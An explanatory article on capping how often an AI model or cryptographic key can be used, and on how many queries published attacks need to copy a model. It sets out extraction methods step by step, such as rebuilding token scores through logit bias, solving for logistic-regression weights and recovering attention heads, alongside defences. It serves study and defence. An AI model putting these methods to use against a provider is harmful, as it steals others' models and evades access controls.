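# Limiting how often a protected AI model or cryptographic key can be used

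## What a usage limit protects and where the count is kept

A usage limit caps how many times someone can query an AI model or use a cryptographic key, without giving them the model or key. For example, a company can run a model on its own servers and charge customers for its replies. Each reply depends on the numbers inside the model, so it reveals a little information about them. A customer who collects enough replies can work out some of those numbers or train a rival model that behaves in much the same way. The replies have to be informative to be worth buying, but the company can limit how many each customer gets.

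A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. They are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model. A language model processes and generates text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and most providers charge by the token. Customers' programs reach the model through an *API* (application programming interface), an agreed format for exchanging requests and responses between programs. A *query* here means one request and its answer. Queries differ in how much they reveal. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes that some services return only the generated text, while others also return the probabilities behind it or let the customer adjust how the model selects words.

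In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed that a paying customer could recover the entire last layer of weights of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. OpenAI had approved the experiment and helped confirm the result. The layer is a small part of either model, but nobody had previously extracted precise weights from a commercial language model through its API.

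Their attack works because a language model computes its token scores from a much shorter list of numbers. To choose the next token, the model condenses the text so far into a list of *h* numbers, then multiplies that list by a matrix **W** to get one score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than *h*. The LLaMA models, for example, have 32,000 tokens and an *h* between 4,096 and 8,192, so each list of 32,000 scores has only *h* independent numbers behind it. The attacker sends random prompts and collects the score lists. The first *h* lists are independent of each other, and every later list is a weighted sum of earlier ones, so the attacker can find *h* by counting the independent lists. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with an *h* of 2,048, this count rose with each query until it reached 2,048 and then stayed there. A standard decomposition of the same lists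 also yields **W**, up to a change of coordinates that the attacker cannot determine from the answers alone.

OpenAI's API did not return full score lists, so the team rebuilt each one from several queries, using an option that let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to make the attack harder. The attack matters for usage limits because it has a threshold. The attacker could not identify *h* with fewer than 2,048 score lists from Pythia but could with slightly more. Most copying has no such threshold and improves gradually as the attacker collects more answers.

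### Extraction, distillation and theft

*Model extraction*, which many researchers call model stealing, means copying a model's parameters or behaviour by querying it. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) set out the usual vocabulary in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*. The attacker queries a *target model* and trains a *substitute model* on the pairs of inputs and answers. The substitute has high *accuracy* if it does the target's job well, and high *fidelity* if it gives the same answers as the target, including the mistakes. Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers with methods for copying behaviour, 47 of them about image classifiers, so there is less research on language models than the size of the field suggests.

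*Distillation* means training one model on another's outputs, and much of it is ordinary engineering. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller versions. OpenAI sells tools that let business customers distil its models. Distillation without permission is a form of model extraction. Permission is a better test than access, which *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) uses to distinguish the two. The survey says that traditional distillation can use the original model's parameters, while extraction has only inputs and outputs. But Oliynyk and colleagues note that in one established strand of distillation the new model learns from outputs alone, so the training can be identical in the two cases.

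*Weight theft* is stealing the file itself, for example by breaking into a server or bribing an employee. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular's summary of a report its chief executive co-wrote with the research organisation RAND, counts 38 distinct ways to attempt it.

A cap on queries can slow extraction, including unauthorised distillation. It does not protect against weight theft, because a thief who has the weights can run the model on other machines, where the provider cannot count queries. Conversely, CNAS observes that American companies' spending on securing their weights does not help against distillation, which does not require access to them.

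How a cap slows extraction is easiest to see in the survey's notation. The attacker's haul is a set of pairs

D = {(xᵢ, M(xᵢ)) : i = 1, …, N},

where M is the target model, each xᵢ is a prompt, and the attacker's budget bounds N. A cap lowers N. It leaves alone what each pair is worth, which depends on how much the API returns and how cleverly the attacker picks the prompts. The survey's worry is that well-aimed prompts will bring N down so far that an attacker finishes before any defence reacts. Still, limits do raise the cost. RAND's *Model Extraction* rates these attacks as relatively easy where a service has no access controls or query limits, since an attacker can then gather thousands of pairs and train a copy for a fraction of the original cost.

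Some attackers infer a model's structure or weights from the power draw, electromagnetic emissions or response time of the machine running it, rather than from the model's answers. A query cap hinders these attackers only to the extent that their measurements require sending inputs.

### API keys and cryptographic keys

The word "key" covers two quite different secrets, and people limit the use of both.

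An *API key* is a secret string that a customer's program attaches to each request so that the provider can tell whose account to charge. It doesn't encrypt or sign anything, but anyone who copies it can spend the owner's money. In February 2026 this apparently happened to a three-person startup in Mexico that normally spent about $180 a month with Google. According to the developer's account in Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky-high AI costs for startup*, a stolen key ran up $82,314 in charges for Google's Gemini models between 11 and 12 February, equal to 38 years of the firm's usual spending. If the charges built up evenly over 48 hours, a $500 cap would have stopped the thief in under twenty minutes. The developer deleted the key and replaced the firm's other credentials, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*, but the bill was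 harder to get rid of.

A *cryptographic key* is a secret number that its owner uses to encrypt, decrypt or sign data. Suppose a software publisher signs each update with such a key, and customers' computers install anything with a valid signature. The publisher keeps the key in a *hardware security module* (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys on request and never reveals them. An intruder who takes over the publisher's build server cannot copy the key, but can have the HSM sign one piece of malware after another. Even if the publisher then deletes the key, customers' computers will go on accepting the signed malware until each of them is set to reject the key. If the publisher issues one update a month and has capped the key at fifteen signatures, the intruder gets at most fifteen, and the publisher notices when its own next update fails.

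The same kind of cap therefore guards against different harms for a model and a signing key. A model's owner mostly worries about the combined effect of many answers. A single use of a signing key can be disastrous on its own, and the cap only limits how many times that happens.

### Rate limits, quotas and lifetime counts

A *rate limit* caps uses per unit of time. A *quota* caps total uses over a longer period, such as a billing month. A *lifetime count* is a quota that never resets.

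Anthropic's Claude API documentation, *Rate limits*, has examples of the first two. Standard rate limits start at 1,000 requests per minute for a given model. Monthly spending is also capped, at $500 for customers on the lowest standard tier and $200,000 for those on the highest. For a lifetime count, Thales' *Object Usage Count* describes how the owner of a Thales HSM can set a usage limit on an individual key. The HSM adds one to a stored count at each operation. Once the count reaches the limit, any attempt to encrypt, decrypt, sign or verify with that key returns an error.

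These caps differ in how well they stop a patient attacker. A rate limit of 1,000 requests per minute would let 2,048 queries through in just over two minutes and 1.44 million in a day. Its purpose is largely to share out capacity. The monthly spending cap would stop a small customer long before it reached such totals, and a cap of 100 queries a day would spread the same 2,048 queries over three weeks. Only a lifetime count would stop the attacker permanently. But few companies want to cut off a good customer for good, which is why lifetime counts suit keys better than commercial models.

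These words vary in meaning. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026), a draft internet standard, uses "quota" for any allocation of capacity, even one that lasts ten seconds.

### What is counted, who is counted, who keeps the count

Whatever form a limit takes, its designer has to settle three questions.

The draft standard calls what a limit counts the quota unit and defines three: requests, bytes of content, and requests in progress at the same moment. Anthropic sets separate ceilings on requests, input tokens, output tokens and dollars. The choice of unit matters because an attacker will try to use less of whatever the provider counts. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues measured their own attack in both tokens, which cost money, and queries, which take time under a rate limit. Some of their methods used less of one but more of the other. Exemptions matter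 too. Anthropic's input limits for current models exclude text that the service has stored from an earlier request, which is sensible for managing load but lets the model process more text than the stated limit. A customer with a ceiling of 2 million input tokens a minute can process 10 million if four-fifths of them come from storage.

A usage limit must specify whose use it counts. In the draft standard, a quota partition is the division of capacity among clients, users or resources. Anthropic applies its limits to the organisation, so a firm gets no extra allowance by issuing ten API keys to its staff. A party that can pass for ten organisations gets ten allowances. In the copying campaigns that came to light in 2026, one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, according to CNAS.

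Polli and colleagues assume that the server handling a request also enforces the limit. That assumption is reasonable for a web service, but it fails for a key in a customer's phone or a model on a customer's own machine, because the person with the strongest motive to falsify the count also has physical possession of the counter.

### Three places to keep it

The simplest place to keep the count is the provider's own server. The model runs only there, so every query has to pass the counter, and a request over the limit gets an error message. Customers cannot alter the count. Counting is harder when a developer lets others sell access to its model. A request for Claude through Amazon's cloud goes to Amazon, as CNAS points out, and Anthropic may see little or nothing of it, so neither company's count covers everything that one customer does. A defender who keeps the count on a server must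 trust the server, its staff, and the records that tie each account to a real customer.

A designer can also put the counter in protected hardware and hand the hardware over. An HSM in a client's data centre works this way, and so do some phones. Android lets an app create a key with a fixed number of uses. In the version of the code that e Foundation publishes, the system stores the number of uses left and is supposed to invalidate the key when they run out. Wu (2021), in *Limited use key*, a change to Android's source code, added a way for app developers to find out whether a phone's secure hardware can enforce any count, only a count of one, or none. If it can enforce none, ordinary software enforces the limit, and the phone's owner may be able to modify that software. Even good hardware faces *rollback*, in which the holder restores an old saved state and the spent uses become available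 again. A defender who relies on protected hardware must trust its maker, and must trust that the holder can neither open the device nor restore an earlier state.

Finally, some constructions work only a fixed number of times, so nobody has to keep count. The strictest is the one-time program, which its holder can run only once, on one input. Here the defender must trust a mathematical proof and its assumptions about hardware or physics.

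## How many queries it takes to copy a model

The number of queries an attacker needs depends on what they want to copy and how much each answer reveals. Published figures range from a few dozen to hundreds of millions. The lowest come from attacks on small models whose answers are exact enough for the attacker to calculate the parameters directly.

### Solving for the parameters

A *logistic regression* is one of the simplest predictive models. A lender might use one to estimate the chance that a borrower will default, given *d* facts about the borrower. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant β, and converts the total into a probability:

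p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

Here x is the list of inputs and w the list of weights, so the attacker has d + 1 unknowns to find. As Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, pointed out, anyone who sees the exact probability can undo the conversion:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

The attacker chose x and can calculate the left side, so each query gives one linear equation in the unknowns. The attacker needs d + 1 equations to find d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough if none of the equations follows from the others.

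With 100 inputs, the attacker needs 101 queries. The easiest way is to start by setting every input to zero, which leaves only β. If the model returns 0.73, then β is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 0.99. Next the attacker sets the first input to 1 and leaves the rest at zero. If the model returns 0.88, the first weight plus β is about 1.99, so the first weight is about 1. Another 99 queries of the same kind give the other weights. Google's minimum price in 2016 was 50 cents per 1,000 queries, so the whole model would have cost about five cents to copy. The amount of training data makes no difference, because a model trained on ten million loans still has 101 unknowns.

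Tramèr and colleagues tried their attacks on commercial services, targeting models they had trained in their own accounts. A model on Amazon's service that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds to copy. Another, trained on census data, took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input the team tested.

For neural networks the equations are no longer linear, and the attacker cannot know in advance how many queries will be enough. The team attacked a small network with 2,225 parameters that returned probabilities for five classes. With 1,112 queries, the copy agreed with the original on 98.2% of test inputs. Raising that to 99.9% took 4,450 queries, about four times as many. A good copy took fewer queries than the network had parameters because each answer contained five probabilities.

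One defence is to return only the predicted class and hide the probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues could still build copies that matched the original more than 99% of the time, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries. At best, hiding the probabilities slows this attacker as much as cutting the query cap to one hundredth would. It also withholds information from customers who need to know how confident the model is.

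Copying a model can also reduce the number of queries needed for another attack, which reconstructs recognisable faces of people in a face-recognition model's training data. Earlier researchers had used about 20,600 queries per face, or about 800,000 for all 40 people. Tramèr and colleagues copied the model with 41,216 queries, then reconstructed the faces from their copy without querying the original again.

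### The last layer of a language model

Language models are too large for an attacker to solve for every parameter this way. The last-layer attack by Carlini and colleagues is still the best-documented extraction of exact parameters from a commercial language model, and it shows how much the number of queries needed depends on the interface.

The last layer builds every score list from only *h* numbers, so the attacker can find *h*, the model's *width*, by counting how many lists are independent. The attacker counts them with singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that measures how much the lists vary in each independent direction. These measurements, ordered from largest to smallest, are the *singular values*. With exact arithmetic, every singular value after the first *h* would be zero. Real models round their numbers, so the later values are tiny instead, and the attacker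 finds *h* by looking for the sharpest drop from one value to the next.

Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models. For five of them, the estimated width was within one of the true width. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but was estimated at 757. A closer look showed that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

Each score list took many queries to rebuild because OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five likeliest tokens. The API also let customers adjust a chosen token's score with a *logit bias*. The attacker could boost four tokens at a time until they joined the model's likeliest token in the top five, then subtract the boost to find how their scores compared with that token's. Each query therefore revealed four scores. To find a width of 2,048, the attacker needs slightly more than 2,048 lists and slightly more than 2,048 scores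 from each, which takes roughly 2,048 × 2,048 / 4, or a million, queries. To recover the whole layer, the attacker needs a score for every token in the vocabulary.

Carlini and colleagues gave these upper limits and costs for five OpenAI models:

| Model | Width | Queries to find the width | Cost | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
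| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct but asked the team not to publish the last two. The whole-layer attack on babbage took up to 40 million queries, which would take four weeks at a rate limit of 1,000 requests per minute. It cost only $12, so a spending cap of a few hundred dollars would not have stopped it.

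Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the nonlinear layers before the last one. The width is a useful clue to a model's total size, but the last layer alone is not enough to run a chatbot.

### How providers changed their interfaces

In 2023, before OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to the last-layer attack, OpenAI stopped letting customers request log-probabilities at every position in their prompts. Until then, one long query could replace many short ones.

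As one defence, Carlini and colleagues suggested preventing customers from using logit bias and log-probabilities in the same request. An attacker with logit bias alone can still infer the scores by adjusting the biases until the model switches from one token to another, but the team's best method of this kind needed about fifteen times as many queries (3.7 per score instead of 0.25). They also considered limiting the number of biased queries about any one prompt. An attacker could evade this limit by using several accounts, so the provider would have to pool all its customers' queries, which creates privacy risks.

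The changes limited access to token probabilities but did not end it. According to *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), OpenAI's API still offered logit bias and the log-probability of the most likely token. A customer could find any other token's log-probability by searching for the smallest bias that made the model choose that token, with each query halving the remaining uncertainty. In late 2025, *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) identified only OpenAI among the major commercial providers as still giving access to log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models and through workarounds.

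### Later attempts to recover more

Finlayson and colleagues also worked out what it would cost to learn more about the last layer. Just before that layer, most language models rescale their internal list of numbers to a fixed length, so every list lies on the surface of a sphere. The last layer stretches this sphere into a many-dimensional ellipse. An attacker who collects enough outputs can fit the ellipse to remove much of the uncertainty about coordinates that remained for Carlini and colleagues.

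An ellipse in *d* dimensions has roughly d²/2 coefficients, so the attacker needs about that many outputs, and each output takes many queries to collect. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that the queries would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. Recovering the layer of gpt-3.5-turbo this precisely would therefore cost many times more than the thousands of dollars Carlini and colleagues estimated for the same layer. The attacker would then have to fit the ellipse to the outputs. Finlayson and colleagues did this for a model with one million parameters and extrapolated that a 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years on their 64 processors, though they warn that this is only a rough guide.

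Other researchers have begun to study the layers beneath. Nearly all language models are *Transformers*, which alternate between attention layers, where tokens exchange information, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies an attention layer with a single *head*, the unit that computes how much weight each token gets. The head uses a *d* × *d* matrix W to set the weights and a list v of *d* numbers to determine what each token contributes to the output.

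The method is close to the one for logistic regression. If the attacker sends a single token, the head gives that token all the weight, so the answer depends only on v, and *d* such queries recover v. When the attacker sends two tokens, the head divides the weight between them using the same S-shaped formula that logistic regression uses for probabilities. Inverting the formula gives the attacker one linear equation in the entries of W per query. W has d² entries, so the total is d² + d queries, or 10,100 for a width of 100.

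Real attention layers add up the outputs of many heads. Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that different sets of parameters can then produce identical answers to every possible query, so no number of queries can distinguish them. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, avoided this problem by merging heads that always assign the same weights and recovering the merged version. The attacker sends one unusual token followed by more and more copies of another. Each head's response fades at its own rate as the copies accumulate, and 2H such queries are enough to separate H heads. The full attack on a single layer of width d takes exactly 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries. That is 319,985 queries for 8 heads and a width of 100, and about 2.1 billion for 32 heads and a width of 4,096, dimensions found in models with several billion parameters.

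None of these counts applies to a commercial API. Kim and Kim assume that the attacker can feed any numbers straight into the layer and see its exact output, but an API accepts only tokens, and dozens of other layers process them before the customer sees anything. Kim and Kim also show that for some layers a tiny error in the output can cause a very large error in the recovered parameters. Work on feed-forward layers has the same limitation. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026), the attacker queries one block directly, and the experiments do not test whether the block's output can be inferred from a whole model's answers.

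Copying a model takes far fewer queries when customers can get closer to its inner layers. Some services use *secure inference*, a protocol that lets a customer and a provider run a model together without revealing the customer's data or the provider's weights. One way to hide the weights is to shuffle the model's intermediate values. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) describes an attack that undoes enough of the shuffling to recover working weights. The number of queries it needs is at least four times the model's width, or 16,384 for a width of 4,096. Such a service could therefore need a much lower query cap than would be practical for a chatbot.

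### Copying what a model can do

Most attackers who want a rival product can train their own model on the target's answers without obtaining its parameters. The number of queries this takes depends heavily on what their model can already do.

The best-known example using few queries is *s1* (2025), in which Muennighoff and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini. The model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 27% to 50%, a large gain from very little data, although the competition has only 30 questions.

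The attack took about 59,000 queries, although the student needed only 1,000 of the answers. The team had Gemini answer all 59,000 questions, then selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. Training on a random 1,000 gave a much smaller improvement, while training on all 59,000 did only slightly better than the selected set. An attacker who could recognise good questions in advance would need far fewer queries, but one who had to see the answers first might need nearly as many. The student was also already a capable model. A thousand examples can teach such a model to reason at greater length, but they could not have taught it mathematics from nothing.

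More answers do not always help. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the target and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to copy it from text alone. They ran four attacks with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries:

- SeqKD trains the student directly on the target's answers to a fixed pool of questions.
- SODA starts from SeqKD's student and teaches it to prefer the target's answers to its own.
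- Model Leeching puts questions into templates and keeps only the final answer from each reply.
- QEDKS starts with a few questions and generates more from templates and from the target's replies.

Accuracy is the average score on six public tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Similarity is how closely the student's answers match the target's on 3,000 other prompts, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and unrelated text scores around 0.

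| Attack | Accuracy, 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 | Similarity, 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.7% | 61.1% | 60.5% | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.9% | 61.1% | 61.4% | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.7% | 61.1% | 56.3% | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.9% | 59.1% | 57.7% | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 |

Only SODA became more accurate at each step, and it gained barely half a percentage point from a hundredfold increase in queries. Model Leeching lost more than five points. SeqKD and SODA kept their accuracy at 10,000 queries, but their answers became much less like the target's and far more repetitive. The share of repeated four-word sequences in SeqKD's answers rose from 12% to 46%. QEDKS lost accuracy, but its answers stayed as similar to the target's as before. It was also the attack whose questions detectors recognised more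 easily.

These results are weak evidence that 100 queries are enough to copy a 70-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues give no score for the student before training, and it was already a competent assistant. SeqKD updated the student once for every 32 examples or more, so 100 queries allowed at most four small updates. All four students also had nearly the same similarity after 100 queries. The most likely explanation is that the 100-query scores mostly reflect the student as Meta released it, and none of the four attacks had improved it much by that point.

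A determined attacker might do better with the same 10,000 queries. Four-fifths of the question pool came from ordinary chatbot conversations, whereas the accuracy tests were about science, mathematics and common sense. The team also kept each attack's training settings fixed as the data grew. The benchmark does establish that the number of queries is a poor guide to the quality of the copy unless one also knows which questions the attackers asked and how they trained the copy.

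Two models can also give similar answers but differ greatly in ability. Oliynyk and colleagues cite earlier work in which open models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its style but were much less reliable on facts.

### How far to trust published counts

Image classifiers have a longer record of attacks, and Oliynyk and colleagues compared the query counts in papers on those attacks. Most experiments used fewer than 50,000 queries. Attackers who had real pictures to send typically used between 0.01 and 1 query per picture in the target's training set. Both the number of pictures they had and the number of queries they could send limited these attackers.

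*Data-free* attacks use artificial images instead and need many more queries, at least 100 per training picture. CIFAR-10, the most common test set in these papers, has 50,000 small training pictures, so an attack at that rate would need five million queries. Oliynyk and colleagues doubt that such attacks threaten models with more complex tasks. In a survey they cite, outsiders usually could not query deployed AI systems at all, and some of those that accepted queries allowed fewer than 100 or fewer than 1,000. However, unlimited access was the second most common answer. The argument is also weaker for language models on public APIs, where a customer allowed 1,000 requests per minute could send five million in three and a half days.

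The published counts are also hard to use as safety thresholds because many papers report the largest number of queries the researchers allowed themselves, and the copy may have stopped improving long before that. An attack that succeeded with 50,000 queries might have succeeded with 20,000. Results also depend on the model being copied. One method that sends random noise can copy classifiers of handwritten digits but fails on CIFAR-10. An attacker who wants only part of a model's abilities gets a better copy with the same number of queries, as one study found by copying a classifier's behaviour on only some of its classes. A company that sets its cap just under a published figure is therefore assuming that attackers will be no more efficient than the researchers and will want to copy at least as much of the model.

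| Attacker's aim | Information returned | Queries needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of a logistic regression with d inputs | Exact probability | d + 1 (101 for d = 100) | Tramèr and colleagues |
| 99.9% agreement with a network of 2,225 parameters | Five class probabilities | 4,450 | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Over 99% agreement with small models | Predicted class only | Up to 100 times as many as with probabilities | Tramèr and colleagues |
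| Width of babbage | Top five log-probabilities, with logit bias | Under 4 million | Carlini and colleagues |
| Last layer of babbage, up to a change of coordinates | Top five log-probabilities, with logit bias | Under 40 million | Carlini and colleagues |
| More exact last layer of babbage-002 | Log-probabilities | About 1.2 million outputs, each taking many queries | Finlayson and colleagues |
| One isolated attention layer with H heads and width d | Exact output for any numerical input | 4Hd² − 2H + 1 | Kim and Kim |
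| Better mathematical reasoning in a capable 32-billion-parameter model | Reasoning and answers | 1,000 examples, selected from about 59,000 | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| Imitation of a 70-billion-parameter model by an 8-billion-parameter one | Text only | No consistent gain between 100 and 10,000 | Liu and colleagues |
| Imitation of an image classifier, using real pictures | Class or probabilities | Usually 0.01 to 1 per training picture | Oliynyk and colleagues |
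| Imitation of an image classifier, using artificial pictures | Class or probabilities | At least 100 per training picture | Oliynyk and colleagues |

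## Choosing what to count and setting the number

A provider can cap requests, input tokens, output tokens, spending, or an estimate of how much information the answers reveal. With any of these units, some harmless customers will look like heavy users and some attackers will look like light users.

| Unit | Harmless use that it overstates | Copying that it understates |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | A shop sends thousands of product reviews one at a time and wants one word back for each | An attacker packs fifty questions into one request |
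| Input tokens | A lawyer submits a 300-page contract and asks for a short summary | An attacker asks short questions and collects long answers |
| Output tokens | A programmer has the model write pages of routine code | An attacker needs only a word or a number from each answer |
| Money | A firm runs an expensive model over the same files every day | An attacker queries a cheap model |
| Estimated information | A researcher asks about unusually varied subjects | An attacker sends questions that resemble ordinary ones |

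A provider that counts requests also has to decide whether to count repeated prompts. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) distinguishes an attacker's query budget, the total number of calls, from its data budget, the number of distinct prompts available. An attacker with few good prompts can send each one many times and keep the best answers. A cap on total calls would limit this, unlike a cap on distinct prompts, but it would also count 43,200 requests a month from a customer whose software sends the same test prompt every minute to check that the service is working.

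Output tokens seem closest to what someone copying a model wants, since the answers become the training data. But short answers can be more useful than their length suggests. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's small model Haiku attempted a problem, sent ten yes-or-no questions to the much larger Opus, and then revised its answer. Opus's replies contained ten bits in total, whereas its full answers averaged between 164 and 1,083 tokens. After revising, Haiku solved between 7% and 72% of the problems that it had failed and Opus could solve, depending on the test.

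Most of that improvement probably came from Haiku thinking for longer. Haiku solved 19% of the school mathematics problems it had previously failed when it answered its own ten questions, and 23% with Opus's help. On a harder competition, it did slightly better without Opus. The clearest benefit from Opus was in geometry, where the figure rose from 28% to 37%. So a cap on output tokens can miss some transfer of knowledge, but the experiment doesn't show that ten bits are worth as much as a full answer.

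A spending limit combines input and output in one number that customers understand. But prices mostly follow the cost of running the model, which is why the 40-million-query attack on babbage cost only $12.

### Estimating what the answers reveal

What a provider would ideally count is how much an attacker has learned. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) covers experiments on seven language models in which the number of queries an attack needed, N, was inversely proportional to the information revealed by each answer, I:

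N ∝ 1/I

An attacker needs half as many answers if each one reveals twice as much. Letting attackers see the model's reasoning or its token scores added about half a bit per answer, and the median number of queries needed to bypass a model's safety rules fell from thousands to tens. These attackers wanted hidden instructions and forbidden answers rather than a copy of the model, so the figures are weak evidence about extraction. But they are a good reason to lower a cap whenever the interface becomes more informative.

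*Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) measures the risk of an attacker extracting a memorised passage of training data by the number of attempts needed. This is at least 2ᵇ, where b depends on how likely the model is to produce the passage. A cap of 1,000 attempts is useful if b is 20, because the attacker needs at least about a million, but useless if b is 0, because one attempt may be enough.

*Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to estimate an attacker's progress in copying a *decision tree*, a model that puts each input through a series of tests until it reaches an end point, or *leaf*, which gives the answer. The monitor trains its own tree on the answers a customer has received, then checks how well that tree sorts a validation set S of examples supplied by the model's owner.

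The monitor starts with the *entropy* of the validation set, which measures how mixed its classes are:

Entropy(S) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of examples in class i. The tree T divides S among its leaves, and the *information gain* is the amount by which this reduces the average entropy:

IG(S, T) = Entropy(S) − Σ (|Sₗ| / |S|) Entropy(Sₗ)

Sₗ is the set of examples that reach leaf l. The customer's *extraction status* is the information gain of the monitor's tree as a percentage of the information gain of the owner's tree.

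Suppose the validation set has 100 loan applications, 50 good ones that should be approved and 50 bad ones that should be refused. Its entropy is 1 bit. The owner's tree separates them perfectly, so its information gain is 1 bit. The monitor's tree puts 45 good applications and 15 bad ones in one leaf, and 5 good and 35 bad in the other. The leaves have entropies of 0.81 and 0.54, which average 0.70 when weighted by size. The gain is therefore 0.30 bits, and the extraction status is 30%. But the monitor's tree classifies 80 of the 100 applications correctly, so an owner who waited for a status of 80% would act much too late.

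Kesarwani and colleagues also tried a measure that takes less computation. It records the range of inputs a customer has explored in each leaf and calculates how much of the total space those ranges cover. On one dataset, an attacker who sent 1,000 well-chosen queries reached a status of 28%. Three such accounts together reached 51%, and five reached 69%.

Both methods were tested only on decision trees, which a monitor can retrain in moments. To use either method on a large language model, a company would have to train a separate copy for every customer it wanted to watch.

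### Charging for leakage in computing time

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) uses a measure from *differential privacy* to avoid retraining a copy. A randomised procedure is ε-differentially private if adding or removing any one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. When ε is small, someone who sees the result learns very little about whether that record was in the data.

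These privacy losses add up. If a procedure answers k queries with losses ε₁ to εₖ, the total loss is at most

ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ

A hundred answers with a loss of 0.01 each therefore have a total loss of at most 1. Dziedzic and colleagues keep a running total of this kind for each account and make the customer's computer work harder as it grows:

1. The model's owner trains many "teacher" models on separate parts of the training data, and they vote on each query. A nearly unanimous vote has a low privacy cost, because no single training record could have changed the outcome. A close vote costs more.
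2. The server adds the cost to the account's total and compares it with the total expected of an ordinary customer after the same number of queries.
3. The server sets a puzzle whose solving time grows exponentially with the difference, as 1.0075 raised to that power. A difference of 100 roughly doubles the time, and a difference of 1,000 multiplies it by more than 1,700.
4. The customer's computer searches for a string of characters that, when added to one from the server, produces a scrambled code starting with k zeros. This takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, but the server can check the solution in one step.
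5. The server releases the answer.

Dziedzic and colleagues tested the method with several attacks. These results are for a model that recognises handwritten digits:

| Who is querying | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of a model trained on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 84 seconds | 98.4% |
| CopyCat, which sends unrelated photographs | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 5.9 hours | 92.7% |
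| DataFree, which sends artificial images | 2 million | 4 hours | 3.2 days | 95.2% |
| MixMatch, which sends realistic digits | 8,000 | 59 seconds | 67 seconds | 99.5% |

The puzzles made CopyCat take almost 290 times as long but barely slowed the ordinary customer. However, they also barely slowed MixMatch, which produced the best copy. Even the ordinary customer received enough information to train a model that was 98.4% accurate.

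This happens because differential privacy measures what an answer reveals about individual training records. If every teacher agrees that an image shows a seven, the answer reveals almost nothing about any one record, but a copier can still use it as a correct label. The puzzles mainly burden attackers who lack realistic data. They may also burden honest customers with unusual data, because the teachers are more likely to disagree on it.

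The penalty is also small in absolute terms, since an attacker can easily run one computer for six hours. Dziedzic, Kaleem and Papernot suggest in a blog post that a provider could instead raise the price of queries that leak more. A provider of large language models would have a more basic difficulty with the number of teachers, because this version of the method used 250 for the digit model and 50 for a model that classified small photographs.

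### Making answers worse as an account explores

Another way to limit how much information users can extract is to reduce the quality of the answers. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) does this for *encoders*, which convert an image into a long list of numbers that customers can use to train their own classifiers. A customer sorting photographs of shoes will receive fairly similar lists, while someone trying to copy the whole encoder needs much more varied ones.

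B4B assigns each list to one of 4,096 buckets, with similar lists usually going to the same bucket. It then calculates E, the fraction of buckets that the account has reached, and adds random noise to the answers. The standard deviation of the noise is

σ = λ(e^(ln(α/λ) · E/β) − 1)

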